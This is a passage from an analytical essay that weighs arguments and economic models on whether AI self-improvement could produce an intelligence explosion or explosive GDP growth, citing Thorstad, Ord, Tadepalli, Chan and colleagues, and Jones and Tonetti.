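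Defenders also have an argument that does not depend on Turing. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper argued that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers made the related point that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence. These are good reasons to think that much greater intelligence than ours is possible. They don't show how quickly machines would reach it, because each improvement might still be harder than the last.

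### Falling returns and the supply of machine researchers

Thorstad argues that machine researchers would also face diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. This is correct, but the speed of progress depends on the total effort put into research as well as on how much effort each discovery takes.

The chip figures illustrate this. If capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, an 18-fold rise in the effort per doubling means that each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. Suppose that all the researchers were programs, and that each doubling of chip capacity also doubled their number. The second doubling would need 14% more work from twice as many researchers, so it would take 57% as long as the first. Each later doubling would take 57% as long as the one before it, so infinitely many doublings would take a total of 2.3 times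 as long as the first, even though ideas kept getting harder to find.

The same arithmetic weakens Thorstad's reply to Bostrom. Thorstad concludes from the chip record that resistance was rising, but he defines resistance as the effort needed for one more *unit*, and the 18-fold rise is in the effort needed for one more *doubling*. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per extra transistor had fallen by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence rose in step with transistors, Bostrom's equation would still give hyperbolic growth, only slightly less steep than in Bostrom's example. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his other point, that intelligence rises far more slowly than hardware.

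Another commenter on Harris's summary argued more generally that standard economic models predict hyperbolic growth despite strongly falling returns, provided that AI can replace most human work and that output can buy more AI workers. A defender of the paper replied that it never treated falling returns as decisive, but listed them among several reasons for doubt and asked for a strong argument to overcome them. The defender described the paper accurately, but also conceded that falling returns alone do not settle the matter.

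*Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), the most developed response to Thorstad, builds a mathematical model of when growth accelerates. In its default version, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more hardware. A critic objected that a thousand copies of one system would be less useful than a thousand different people, because the copies share the same blind spots and science often advances through disagreement. Kirk-Giannini answered by imagining a talented engineer called Ava, whom a laboratory could duplicate at will. Copies of Ava could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a laboratory that hires more and more people eventually has to accept less able ones.

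The critic is probably right that the thousandth copy would add less than the second, but progress could accelerate even if copies were worth less than new people. If returns to research fell at the rate they historically have for chips, doubling the number of copies would only have to raise useful research effort by more than 14%. That threshold would be higher if returns fell faster, and AI research may not resemble chip research.

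Weak links are a more serious problem for this reply. Even if a million programs could design a chip in an afternoon, they would have to wait for a factory to make it, and experiments can delay software research in the same way. One of Harris's commenters answered that the inputs to AI progress can sometimes replace each other, since researchers short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it. But the slowest step without a substitute sets a minimum time for each generation, which rules out infinite growth at a finite date but still allows a very large speed-up.

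### Whether "a thousand times more intelligent" means anything

Saying that one thing is a thousand times another requires a scale with a true zero and equal steps, as weight has. No accepted measure of intelligence has both. IQ scores rank people against each other, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. Chalmers accepts that if his argument works on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) likewise warns that growth can look exponential on one measure and linear on another.

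*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) tries to avoid the need to agree on a threshold by defining a "strong singularity" as intelligence that approaches infinity in finite time, and so passes any threshold. This definition works on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm also approaches infinity, but it fails on a scale that has a maximum. For example, if intelligence means the share of some set of problems that a machine can solve, it can never exceed 100%.

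The choice of scale also affects Thorstad's evidence that intelligence rises slowly. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, which is logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Accuracy in weather or protein prediction has a maximum, so gains there must eventually shrink however capable the forecaster becomes. The examples Thorstad cites therefore do not establish how fast intelligence itself has grown, though he can reasonably ask his opponents for a measure that shows exponential gains.

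Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that does not rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. That link has to be checked case by case, and Chalmers expects it more readily for scientific ability than for happiness.

The commenter who appealed to long-run growth also suggested counting research labour instead. If the price of work equivalent to one researcher-year falls fast enough, the world could have a thousand times as much of it, which is a meaningful quantity even if "a thousand times more intelligent" is not. This claim differs from Good's, because a thousand competent researchers may never find what one much better mind would see. They could still work through many problems, and Chalmers thought that quantity and speed might almost make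 up for quality. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years.

### The replies and the progress since 2024

Thorstad's critics have mostly defended a weaker claim than the one he attacked. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying as the strong one and much better supported.

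In the discussion of *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a reader asked why accelerating growth would have to last, since a few days might be enough. The reply was that brief acceleration gives something like population growth from 1800 to 2000, which is impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader objected that the break comes as soon as humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and lose control of their future. If so, the growth needed is much less than the "orders of magnitude" in Thorstad's definition, and his objections are weaker, since falling returns and physical limits mostly affect sustained growth.

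Progress since 2024 has weakened his first reason most. The idea that AI systems can contribute to AI research is no longer speculative. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) forecast that automation would raise the effective workforce of each leading laboratory from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. The rise in Anthropic's code output, which Clark described in October, suggests that AI is already speeding up work there. People were still part of the development loop in May, when Clark (2026) wrote in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* that an AI system able to develop its own successor might come soon. The claim that AI has begun to help improve AI no longer needs extraordinary evidence, but the claim that this process will keep accelerating through dozens of generations still does.

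In his argument about weak links, Thorstad suggested that some algorithms may have little room left for improvement, partly because people have worked on them for a very long time. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so long human effort is now poor evidence that little remains to be found.

His other points about weak links and physical limits stand, because faster research does not by itself build power stations or make atoms smaller. The argument about falling returns also holds, although it matters less if the number of machine researchers grows quickly. The objection that the evidence is local applies to the new evidence as much as to the Turing example. Two years of rapid progress could be the start of a long acceleration, but they could also mean that AI systems are quickly making the discoveries that are easy for them and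 will soon reach harder ones.

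## Models of AI that speeds up its own research

Machine researchers would keep speeding up AI progress only if their numbers or abilities grew faster than new discoveries became harder to make. In recent years, economists and AI researchers have modeled this condition with equations and estimated the terms from data. Most of their models reduce to dA/dt = kA^r, where A measures the quality of AI software and r determines whether progress accelerates.

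Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and A rises 26-fold in ten years. If r is 1, every doubling takes a year, and A rises 1,024-fold in ten years. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, and A reaches infinity after 3.4 years.

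### Where the exponent comes from

The usual starting point is an equation for technology in general, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the percentage growth a team of fixed size achieves halves each time A doubles. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows.

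Automation makes the number of researchers depend on A. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research that one chip can do by running it. If a company has a fixed stock of chips, C, and programs do all its research, then L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Replacing L with CA gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

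So r is now 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. Growth then accelerates even though the company buys no more chips and ideas keep getting harder to find.

Most papers on the subject instead report the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, which is the number of times that efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Many also use the letter r for this ratio, so it is easy to confuse with the exponent, but both pass 1 at the same point. Ord points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion in the amount of machine labour, not in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

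### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI had automated AI research. The evidence comes from particular fields, where researchers compare past growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. Tadepalli (2026) collected the main estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, including one for chess programs by Erdil and colleagues, two by Ho and Whitfill, and one by Davidson and Houlden from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up to the 2025 report.

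| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but three of the five ranges extend below it. Small differences near 1 are almost invisible at first but matter a great deal in the long run. If the first doubling takes a year, exponents of 0.95, 1 and 1.05 in the growth equation give increases of 26-fold, 32-fold and 42-fold after five years. Only the curve with an exponent of 1.05 ever reaches infinity, which takes 29 years.

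The estimates may also be biased in either direction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the working paper that Hinton and Bengio helped to write, notes that the data come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from extra chips, which would make the returns look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, which would make the returns look too low.

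Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast progress could become. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. Software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The calculation assumes that AI has fully automated the research, that returns stay at their historical level, and that nothing else slows the work.

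The model's λ of 1.40 is odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but λ is meant to capture duplicated effort, and other modellers cap it at 1. With λ at 1 and the same returns, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. Progress would still accelerate, but how quickly depends on λ as well as the returns.

### Growth that outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity

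These models raise A to a fixed power mainly because the mathematics is convenient. Ord considers a more general equation, dA/dt = f(A), in which f can be any function. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed of growth at that level, so the time needed to climb from a starting level A₀ to infinity is:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, the curve has a singularity. Starting from A = 1, the integral equals 10 for f(A) = 0.1A² and is infinite for the exponential case, f(A) = 0.1A.

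The integral is also infinite for a growth rate of A log A, Ord's example of growth that eventually exceeds every exponential but stays finite at every point in time. If A starts at 2, it passes 1 followed by a hundred zeros after 5.8 units of time, and 1 followed by a million zeros after 15. Ord suggests that such growth could arise if each of A researchers learned a little from all the others, so that each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. He regards this as a narrow possibility, since any duplicated effort could easily slow the growth.

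Ord also gives a simpler example, in which some measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but remain finite at every date.

### Generation time

All these equations assume that an improvement feeds back into research at once. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build the next, so capability rises in steps, each lasting one generation time. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the generation times shrink too slowly, capability stays finite at every date, however large the gains are.

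One imaginary company produces a successor to its AI every three months, forever. Another also takes three months to produce its first successor, but each later one takes half as long as the one before.

| Months elapsed | Successors at three-month intervals | Successors at halving intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 5.25 | 1 | 3 |
| 5.994 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 2 | infinitely many |
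| 12 | 4 | no value |
| 120 | 40 | no value |

Suppose one company builds a new AI every three months, each twice as capable as the last. Capability grows about a trillionfold in ten years but stays finite, as it would even if each successor squared the capability of the one before. Suppose a second company builds its first successor in three months and each later one in half the time of the one before. It would build infinitely many successors in six months, so capability would become infinite even if each successor added only the same fixed amount. But if the gains halved along with the intervals, the total gain would never exceed twice the first one.

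The second schedule soon becomes absurd, with the twentieth successor taking about 15 seconds to build and the thirtieth about 15 thousandths of a second. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops take only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software that connects it to its tools, but repeating that step without changing the underlying model would soon stop helping. Better methods for a model's main training run take months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Chan and colleagues add that the longest training runs already take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of that wait by improving the same model repeatedly after training, but nobody knows how far this can go.

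A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth but still allows very fast growth. Suppose that the intervals halve until they reach one week, then stay there, and that each successor is 10% better than the last. Capability would then grow 142-fold a year, compared with 46% a year under the three-month schedule. Ord makes a similar point about a constant speed-up. If AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up further, a decade of progress would still happen every year.

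### How the acceleration would end

Ord describes an intelligence explosion in phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling. In this account, a hyperbolic curve could fit only the phase when the generation time is falling.

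Several things could limit how capable a self-improving AI becomes. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The best possible program would still be limited by the chips it runs on, which may perform far below what physics allows. Training data lack much of what people know but have never put into words. Self-improvement might also stall early because of a weakness in the AI system that started it. Two intelligence explosions could therefore stop at very different levels, and neither would necessarily produce a system that knows everything or reasons perfectly.

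Because of such limits, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, though he notes one harmless exception. The average time between a system's errors becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100%. A popular measure of AI progress from the evaluation group METR, the length of task that a system can complete, could similarly become infinite if a system merely became perfectly reliable at a fairly narrow range of computer work.

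### Why capability and efficiency must both improve

The simple model treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that it implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the researcher who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into many tasks. "Capability" is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so the tasks that only humans can do limit overall research output.

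For progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, the returns must exceed 1 for both capability and efficiency. If only efficiency improves, research output hits a limit. At that elasticity, even unlimited computing power can raise output only about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, or about 370-fold if it can do 90% of them. Improving only capability also has a limit, because it spreads the same machine labour over more tasks. If a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to supply the work of 1,000 more, automating further tasks can at most double its research output.

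Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by comparing growth in software efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. This gives returns of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability estimate uses METR's task lengths, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more computing power, and estimates that each doubling of task length lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

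Tadepalli then varied the uncertain inputs across 200,000 simulations. Both kinds of returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, which the paper counts as an intelligence explosion. In 37% only the efficiency returns fell short, in 7% only the capability returns did, and in the remaining 7% both did. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges simply span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Better data on efficiency would also reduce the uncertainty most. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

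The model has large omissions. It sets no limit on computing power for experiments or training, and adding one would make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out AI systems that choose research directions better than any human, except as a gain in efficiency, and it always reserves some tasks for people. Adding superhuman judgement or full automation would probably make an explosion more likely. The data also cover different periods, with the main efficiency estimate running from April 2024 to November 2025 and the staffing figures starting in late 2022.

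### Limits from computing power

Researchers have to test most ideas for improving AI to find out whether they work, and the tests need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments. If a million machine researchers had to share the chips that a few thousand people use now, many of the machines might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

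In the summary of their report, Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so progress could continue to accelerate. This argument works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, but it is weaker if experiments have to grow with the largest models. In that case, a company with a fixed stock of chips would use each gain in efficiency to train a more capable model, and a test at a tenth of that model's scale would still need a tenth as many chips. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unknown whether they must. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and AI systems might find better ways to do so.

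Some improvements also help only in large training runs. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who could account for a roughly 6,900-fold gain in the efficiency of language models from 2012 to 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available computing power. Automated researchers could then discover excellent algorithms and get little from them until somebody built more data centres. This seems to me the most serious objection to the fastest forecasts, because it applies even if machine researchers are at least as able as people.

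### Whether AI research is already accelerating

Cunningham and colleagues assess how strong the feedback loop is today using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI software raises the score by about 4.5 points. They estimate the returns to research at roughly 1, so the loop can sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain also doubles research effort, which means about 15% more effort for each point.

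Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic to estimate how close AI has come to this threshold. Its Claude Opus 4.8 model scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% a point, whereas the threshold of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is too high, so the loop was probably not self-sustaining over this period. But they also think that the gain per point is rising, and an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase.

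Some researchers expect that AI may cause temporary growth spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. Overall efficiency nearly doubles, but further progress then depends on the other step. A spurt like this could look like the start of an intelligence explosion while it lasted.

Reports from the companies give mixed evidence. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Google DeepMind, however, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index rose steadily and that about 88% of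 code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a significant factor in the company's recent gains, as Faridi reported in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* (2026). Both statements can be true. AI can do a large share of the research while the overall pace stays the same, for example if its help only makes up for discoveries becoming harder. An index that the company tracked over time is better evidence of whether progress has accelerated than an executive's explanation of its success.

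The most striking evidence of acceleration concerns the choice of experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 AI models eight open-ended research problems and measured how much computing power each model needed to match the best attempt by a human expert, using 24 experts as a baseline. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then.

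These results affect how much computing power limits research, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments can do as much with a given stock of chips as an ordinary researcher could with twice as many. If this efficiency doubled every three months, the same chips would be 16 times as useful after a year. However, the statistical uncertainty allows anything from about 5 to 130 times, and the faster trend covers less than a year. The test also gives each model a problem to work on, so it does not measure the ability to choose problems, which is much of a good researcher's skill. These gains must eventually run out, because even the best choice of experiments requires enough computing power for one decisive test.

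Recent progress has changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, regularly revises its dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's central estimate for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, reported little further change. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* followed in November 2026. Its authors all said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

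The main evidence for the November forecast was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. It is reasonable to update on this estimate, since the models leave the strength of the feedback loop uncertain. But the estimate covers only one company, and Google DeepMind had found no such effect in its own work a few weeks earlier. The effect may differ between the laboratories, or they may be measuring different things.

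### Why the models say little about how high the curve goes

The models and the recent evidence make it plausible that AI research will become several times faster within a few years, and a tenfold speed-up is a serious possibility. They don't show that such a speed-up is likely to sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips, because the estimated returns are too close to 1 and the need for experiments is too uncertain.

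The growth equation is almost no help in predicting how far AI would improve before the acceleration ended. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software quality passes a thousand times its starting level after 17.7 months and a million times after 18.9, and becomes infinite after 19. A forecaster who knew the date of the explosion to within a month would still not know whether the improvement would stop at a thousandfold or a millionfold.

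Early data could not settle this either. Suppose growth slows in proportion to the fraction of its ceiling that software quality has reached. After quality had risen tenfold, a ceiling at a thousand times the starting level would have slowed growth by 1%, and a ceiling at a million times by 0.001%. No current measure of AI progress is precise enough to detect the difference.

The equation has no ceiling by assumption. It raises A to a fixed power, which makes each discovery harder than the last by the same proportion at every level, so progress can slow down but never has to stop. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the returns must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Davidson and Houlden's model includes the distance to the limits of software, but they have to assume its value. Even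 a reliable figure for that distance would not show how intelligent the final system would be. Software a thousand times as efficient could run a thousand times as many automated researchers on the same chips, but they might be no more able than before.

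## Models of AI and explosive economic growth

Even a very large improvement in AI software would do little for most people unless it led to more or better food, housing, medicine and energy. Economists study this step with models of how different kinds of work combine to produce gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that if software became infinitely productive today, GDP would rise by about 2%. They also ran a simulation in which automation makes incomes infinite before 2060. The two results are compatible because the first calculation fixes the set of tasks that machines can do, while the simulation lets machines take over more tasks.

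### What infinite software would be worth

To sell an iPhone, a company has to design it, manufacture it, market it and look after its customers. Doing one of these tasks very well only partly makes up for doing another badly. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If software becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else, producers use about σ% more of it relative to everything else.

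When σ is 1/2, the equation for output is simple. Let Y be output, X the amount of work that software does, Z the amount of all other work, and a and b constants:

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

In a competitive market, the share of income that goes to software, s, equals the first term on the right divided by the whole. If X becomes infinite, that term vanishes and the other remains:

1/(new Y) = (1 − s)/Y, so new Y = Y/(1 − s)

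Software accounts for about 2% of GDP in the United States, so unlimited software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. Similarly, a commuter who spends 2% of each journey waiting for a lift would save only that 2% if the lift came instantly.

For any σ below 1, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows this factor for software and for a much larger set of tasks worth a third of GDP, roughly the share Jones and Tonetti assume for all cognitive work.

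| σ | Infinite software (2% of GDP) | Infinite cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.9 | 1.2 times | 38 times |
| 0.99 | 7.4 times | 270 quadrillion times |
| 1 or more | infinite | infinite |

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on σ. In the bottom row, where σ is exactly 1, output becomes infinite because the calculation assumes an infinite input, which no real economy will have. Output in that row is proportional to X^0.02, so a billionfold increase in software would raise it by only 51%.

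The figures for cognitive work are probably too low, because the calculation holds all other work constant. Suppose machines took over tasks that now earn half of all wages, and the people who used to do them all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the people already there. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%. "Infinite software" means an unlimited amount of what software does today, so a program that could run a company would take over tasks that the 2% does not include.

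### Evidence on the elasticity

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, had already identified substitution as the main question. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012, but this doesn't show how fast the whole economy will grow, since computing can't replace goods such as food. Growth will rise, perhaps enormously, if information can easily replace other goods and inputs. Otherwise, even rapid progress in computing will eventually stop mattering to the economy.

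An imaginary economy that produces only information and handicrafts shows the effect of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two goods. Productivity grows by 10% a year in information and 1% in handicrafts, and consumers at first spend half their money on each, so total consumption grows by 5.5% a year. If σ is 0.5, the share of spending that goes to information falls as information gets cheaper. After fifty years the share is under 10%, and consumption grows by only 1.9% a year. If σ is 1.5, the same productivity growth raises the share to over 90% after fifty years, and consumption grows by 9.1% a year.

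The history of computers looks more like the first case. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. But the share of income in American private business that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing became cheaper faster than firms found more uses for it, as we would expect if σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti also cite studies of how easily machines replace workers, including a review of many estimates that favours a value of 0.3. They argue that σ between tasks must be lower still, since those studies also count cases where firms hand whole tasks to machines, and they use 0.3 in their model.

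This is good evidence that unautomated tasks hold back the economy, but it is little evidence of how long they will remain unautomated. Within any single task, Jones and Tonetti treat a capable machine as a perfect substitute for a worker. A low σ makes the remaining human tasks a greater obstacle, but machines that can do those tasks remove it.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, note that many arguments against explosive growth rely on a small σ. They consider these fairly weak even if some human work always remains, because the temporary gains would still be massive. Suppose machines could do unlimited amounts of the work that now accounts for 95% of GDP. With σ at 0.5, output would rise twentyfold before the remaining 5% stopped it, which is 16% a year if spread over twenty years. With σ at 0.3, output would rise only 3.6-fold, or 6.6% a year over the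 same period. Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth this century about a 50% chance if AGI arrives.

### How automation can produce steady growth or an explosion

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the spread of electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers. Any model in which automation raises growth has to explain why past automation did not raise it. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) how automation can continue until it is almost complete while the growth rate stays constant.

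In their example, machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. Workers move to the tasks that are left, so each of those gets more labour and total output rises. If σ is 0.3, output per worker grows by about 1.4 times that percentage. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business automates 1.7% of its remaining tasks a year, which would give growth of about 2.4%. The share of tasks that people do falls towards zero, but labour still earns about two-thirds of all income, because the few human tasks are essential and become ever more expensive. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s as a "cost disease", in which spending shifts towards whatever is hardest to improve.

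If machines can do everything, including research, labour no longer limits output, and machines can produce more machines. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy invests 20% of its output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and each dollar of machines initially produces 40 cents of output a year. If machines could do every task from that starting point, each dollar of machines would fund 8 cents of new machines a year and lose 5 cents to wear, so output would grow by 3% a year. If machines became twice as productive, growth would be 11%, and if they became four times as productive, 27%. Research by the machines keeps raising their productivity, so the growth rate keeps rising.

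Even a growth explosion need not end in a singularity, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, use the term "growth explosion" for growth with or without a singularity.

### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Jones and Tonetti's full model has a feedback loop with four steps:

1. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people.
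2. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than workers.
3. Automation and better machines raise output.
4. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces more ideas.

Ideas also get harder to find. When the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes eight times as much research.

To estimate the speed of the loop, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and judge how far American firms had automated each one. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the sector would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. They also estimate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. That minimum depends heavily on the automation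 measurement, which they call "heroic", and falls to 0.1 if the true automation rate was half what ChatGPT reported.

One simulation continues this historical pattern. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, treats this second simulation as a break with the past, and in slides calls it "Moore's Law applies everywhere". Each simulation has three versions, which differ in how many tasks people keep.

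| Tasks that people keep | Historical pattern | Moore's law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| None after some date | Income becomes infinite after 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| A share that shrinks towards zero | Growth rises towards 19% a year | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |
| 3% permanently | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year |

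If the historical pattern continues, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. In the faster simulation, growth is 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040 in the March 2026 version of the paper, and 7.3% and 13% in Jones's slides from May. In the slides, income per person in 2040 is 3.2 times what it would have been with steady 2% growth, and 23.5 times in 2050.

The paper's subtitle is *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, but in several of these scenarios weak links only delay the explosion. Jones concluded in May that growth could explode, "but slowly". Growth of 13% a year is still fast by ordinary standards, since it doubles an economy in less than six years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

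The faster simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year (4.7% in the slides), about twice the real rate at the time, so the first years of the simulated boom did not happen. If machines throughout the economy began to improve at that speed only in 2030, the explosion would probably come around 2070.

### How close the historical pattern is to exploding

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop with one number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1 and the population grows at a rate n, income per person eventually grows at a steady rate:

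growth = Φn/(1 − Φ)

Φ is 2.06 for the computer industry. For private business, it is 0.95 in the version where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. If the population grows by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives eventual growth of 19%, while 0.90 would give 9% and 0.99 would give 99%. Nobody can measure Φ accurately enough to choose between these values.

The formula also requires the population to keep growing. If n is zero and Φ is below 1, growth in income per person eventually falls to zero. Most forecasters expect the world's population to peak this century, so eventual growth of 19% is doubtful for a reason unrelated to AI. If Φ is above 1, the explosion does not need a growing population, because machines supply the extra research.

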